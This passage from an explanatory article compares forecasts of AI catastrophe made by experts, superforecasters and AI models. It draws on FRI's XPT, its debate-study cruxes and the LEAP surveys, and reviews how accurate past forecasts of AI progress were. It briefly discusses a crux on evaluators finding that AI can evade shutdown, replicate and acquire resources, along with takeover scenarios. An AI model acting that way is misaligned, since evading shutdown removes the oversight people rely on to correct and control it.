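Each group's top question was about its own peers. The skeptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more in 2030. If that happened, the median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic would not change their estimate. The concerned group would learn something from a change among superforecasters, though much less than the skeptics would.

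Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may defer to their social or intellectual peers, or may assume that if people whose judgement they trust have changed their minds, some surprising new evidence must have turned up. FRI considers the second explanation more likely but left it to future work to distinguish between them. A skeptic called Gus said that any response to the alignment researchers would depend on why they had changed their minds, which fits the second explanation. By contrast, the skeptic who doubled a forecast to move closer to everyone else's seems more deferential, though following a crowd can be a sensible way to use information.

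Rosenberg and colleagues take this mutual distrust as evidence that the dispute goes beyond facts about AI, because people who disagree only about facts should change their minds when they learn new ones. But they say the discussions gave participants little new evidence about AI's future, so the discussions were a weak test of this idea. XPT participants tended to rate AI, biological and nuclear risk all high or all low, which is better evidence that their general outlooks differ.

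### Selection and feedback

According to FRI's full report on the XPT, about 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Many people in this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, consider AI a leading threat to humanity. People who already fear extinction may be drawn both to the movement and to careers studying the danger, which would raise the experts' median forecast even if none of them reasoned badly. But the 42% covers experts in every field, not just AI. It also doesn't show which came first, since someone who studies AI risk and finds the arguments convincing has a good reason to start attending. Stronger evidence would be whether experts who had never been to a meetup gave lower forecasts.

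Whether one uses the experts' or the superforecasters' forecasts can decide a policy question. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses forecasts from the XPT to weigh the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, faster science is harmful for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold is far higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, despite working at Open Philanthropy, which funded the debate study.

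One argument for that preference is that experts on extinction get no corrective feedback. A forecaster who overrates the chance of an election upset loses points within months and can learn from the mistake. Someone who overrates the chance of extinction never finds out, because people who put the risk at 3% and people who put it at 0.3% both expect another year without extinction. Pessimism could therefore persist untested in the field for decades.

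Superforecasters learned their habits on short, ordinary questions. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a long-running forecasting competition in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. Predicting little change is usually right over such a period, but that habit could mislead people about a fast-moving technology, and superforecasters did underestimate some AI progress. Superforecasters have also had no more feedback on extinction forecasts than experts have. The longest test that Rosenberg and colleagues mention covered 25 years of world politics. On at least some types of question, experts' 25-year forecasts were more accurate than simple extrapolation from base rates, but much less accurate than their two-year forecasts. This gives some reason to value subject knowledge in long-range forecasting, though forecasts to 2100 look much further ahead than 25 years.

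### Ignorance and bias

Skeptics may know less about AI safety, but superforecasters' lack of technical training cannot be the only reason for the disagreement, because AI specialists are split in the same way. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool that people can switch off, and in the other, it is an agent that will develop drives of its own.

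Experts who knew less about safety research leaned towards the tool view. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Another 21% knew it at least fairly well, which the abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. Among those familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

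The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry about AI may also lead people to read about it, rather than the reverse. Field gave each participant one of four short readings (three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article), and opinions barely changed after any of them. FRI's skeptics read far more, and their opinions did not change much either. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so neither side was better informed on both subjects.

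Field acknowledges that the sample was small, that only about 10% of the people contacted replied, and that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey, which followed the reading. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the work. The survey covered only a few arguments and objections, and could not show whether any change of opinion lasted.

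FRI raised motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach, as a possible cause of the gap but did not test for it. It could affect either side. A safety researcher's job, funding and friendships may depend on the danger being real. A superforecaster may not want to risk a reputation for sober judgement by predicting the end of the world. Participants sometimes suspected each other of something similar. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time among people who agreed with them, while Wesley thought the skeptics found the risks plausible but then assumed a good ending without being able to say how it would happen. Karger leaves open both that the experts are biased towards high estimates and that the superforecasters don't know enough.

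Temperament may also help explain the disagreement. FRI noticed that the skeptics met deadlines more often, answered more email and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether the skeptics were more conscientious. Some early readers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. FRI gave no personality tests, and the skeptics' longer hours may partly reflect their extra reading and seminars.

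## What forecast accuracy and newer surveys add

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The questions covered AI benchmarks, green energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

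FRI also scored two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

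### The record on AI

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. FRI looked at forecasts for three language-model benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts), and for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Probability given to the actual outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
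|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on these four results, but four results are a short record. All four came from the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. The experts also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

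Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on green technology, which progressed more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters predicted less change than experts on both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate on the first and more accurate on the second. This may be part of why the two groups' overall scores were level.

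FRI then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither skeptics nor worried experts can therefore claim that the more accurate forecasters share their view. The result also somewhat weakens the tournament's earlier, tentative evidence for the skeptics, which was that participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. But FRI had only 38 questions for ranking individuals, only a few of them about AI, so it could have missed a modest link.

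Other evidence suggests that superforecasters have been cautious about AI more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

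*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

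Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but they were often also too slow. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. This combination fits the views of the skeptics in the debate study fairly well, since they had expected capable AI to arrive long before it changed how the world works. Concerned participants would also expect to see the same combination a few years before a takeover.

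Todd's comparison is less systematic than FRI's because it mixes formal forecasts with looser public statements, and Todd chose which ones to include. Some forecasters did well, at least over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual score. The same forecasters were close on most other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

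### The 2026 survey of AI catastrophe

Since June 2025 FRI has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. In a survey run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, FRI asked about an AI-caused catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in the XPT. It also asked the experts to assume slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work. The first row below comes from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and the other two from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

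| AI catastrophe, median LEAP expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI's summary of the survey gives no superforecaster median for this question, so it does not show whether experts and superforecasters still disagree about catastrophe as much as they did in 2022.

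The LEAP experts' 5% for 2100 is well below the 12% from the XPT's AI experts. Much of the difference could come from who answered. The XPT's experts had signed up for months of discussion about existential risk, and many had links to effective altruism. LEAP covers AI in general and recruited professors of computer science, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, so people who already feared extinction had less reason to join.

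The mix of professions probably matters less. In the first three LEAP surveys, FRI compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, roughly as many as chance would produce. But those questions were about AI progress, and the professions could still disagree about catastrophe.

The two studies differ in other ways too. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with four months of forecasting and argument in the XPT. The XPT paid people for predicting one another's long-range answers. LEAP's question specified a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which some people may read as excluding a war or pandemic in which AI played only a part. The fall from 12% to 5% is therefore not evidence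 that AI experts have become less worried since 2022. For 2030, the LEAP experts' forecast was nearly the same as the XPT experts' 0.35%, although it covered only about half as much time.

FRI did publish both groups' answers about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if it happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

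Superforecasters, then, do not think AI is harmless. In the debate study, too, skeptics and concerned participants agreed fairly well about disasters that most people would survive. But 50 deaths is far fewer than some 800 million, and agreement about the risk of the first is little evidence of agreement about the second. In their written explanations, LEAP forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, much as participants in the debate study had.

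### Superforecasters now expect more from AI

LEAP can also follow the same people over time, so it gives better evidence of changing views than a comparison with the XPT. In LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. FRI repeated the question in the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

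The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between them roughly halved in nine months. The level superforecasters most often chose as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

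FRI's summary doesn't explain why people changed their minds, but nine months of visible progress seems a likelier cause than persuasion. The scale measures importance, whether good or bad, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more fear. A larger share of superforecasters (69.8%) than experts (57.5%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The two groups seem to have the same disagreement as in 2022, except that they now mostly agree about how fast AI will progress.

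### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

Most of the debate study's cruxes have a 2030 deadline, but events have already made some of the forecasts out of date. The table, with figures from Rosenberg and colleagues, shows each group's median probability of a "yes" to each crux, followed by its median forecast of existential catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no".

| Crux | Chance of "yes": concerned / skeptics | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
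|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes long, bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.78% | 1% / 0.10% |
| XPT superforecasters reach 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.67% | 1% / 0.02% |

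The clearest case is the mathematics question, which asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. Kai Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day.

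An AI system counted as "responsible for" a solution only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would agree that prompts to it had produced the key pieces. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict panel might hesitate to count that proof. But one solution is enough, and OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, in September. The answer is therefore "yes" in substance, more than three years before the deadline.

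The skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had, so the skeptics made the better forecast. Both groups did better than the AI researchers in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, where the median date for such a solution was about 2054. The mathematical result settled a crux but left the disagreement about extinction almost unchanged, because neither side had expected to learn much from the answer. After a "yes", the skeptics' median risk estimate would be 0.12%, and the concerned group's would be slightly lower than after a "no". Participants spent about ten minutes on the question and gave few reasons, so it is unclear why a "yes" would reassure anyone.

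The coding question asked whether AI could "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. The Riemann proof is far longer, but Lean rejects any invalid step, whereas ordinary software can run for years with hidden mistakes. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Most people would not call a model that fails one time in five reliable. Both groups expected a "yes", which still looks likely but would not change the median skeptic's forecast.

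AI is also close to meeting the forecasting crux. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports FRI's finding from July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's own test. But to meet the crux, an AI must beat the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. The concerned group thought this more likely than the skeptics did. If it happens, the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would double from 0.1% to 0.2%.

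The study's most useful crux, on dangerous capabilities, is still unresolved. The answer is "yes" only if evaluators find all three abilities (planning replication, acquiring resources and evading shutdown) in real conditions or a close simulation. As of late 2026, no evaluator appears to have published a finding of all three. James, the skeptic who compared humanity to an immune system, warned that even a "yes" might mean "only barely", with abilities too weak to threaten anyone. The expected narrowing of the disagreement depended on a "no". That answer can't come before the end of 2030, so the crux can do little to bring the sides together for another four years.

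The question about superforecasters changing their minds also cannot be answered until FRI surveys the XPT's superforecasters again in 2030. Its 5% threshold is about 13 times their 2022 median. LEAP's superforecasters are a separate panel, so their higher ratings of AI's importance do not count towards the answer. If the XPT superforecasters stay below 5%, the median skeptic would lower their own forecast to 0.02%, and the median concerned participant to about 17%.

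Some of the XPT's own questions also resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists; experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. FRI plans to use the new answers to test whether accuracy over five to eight years correlates with any particular view of existential risk, since accuracy over three years did not.

### Asking AI for the forecast

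In September 2026 FRI began publishing risk forecasts from AI models. It takes the median of four leading models' answers. On 10 September, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual answers varied widely. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

FRI takes these numbers seriously mainly because the models do well on ForecastBench, but, as with the superforecasters' record, accuracy on short-run questions may not carry over to long-run ones. Scott Alexander, who had criticised the XPT's discussions, accepts that AI now matches or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. But he adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers still need to learn how quickly this performance declines on other kinds of question. A question about catastrophe by 2100 is very different from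 one about an election or a commodity price. Among the XPT's human participants, accuracy on short-run questions had no visible connection with estimates of long-run risk, and nobody has shown such a connection for AI models.

The models' forecasts also can't be treated as an independent third opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web and reads sources before answering, and those sources may include earlier human forecasts. The models' 12.3% for 2100 is almost identical to the XPT experts' 12%, but they may have found that figure in their searches.
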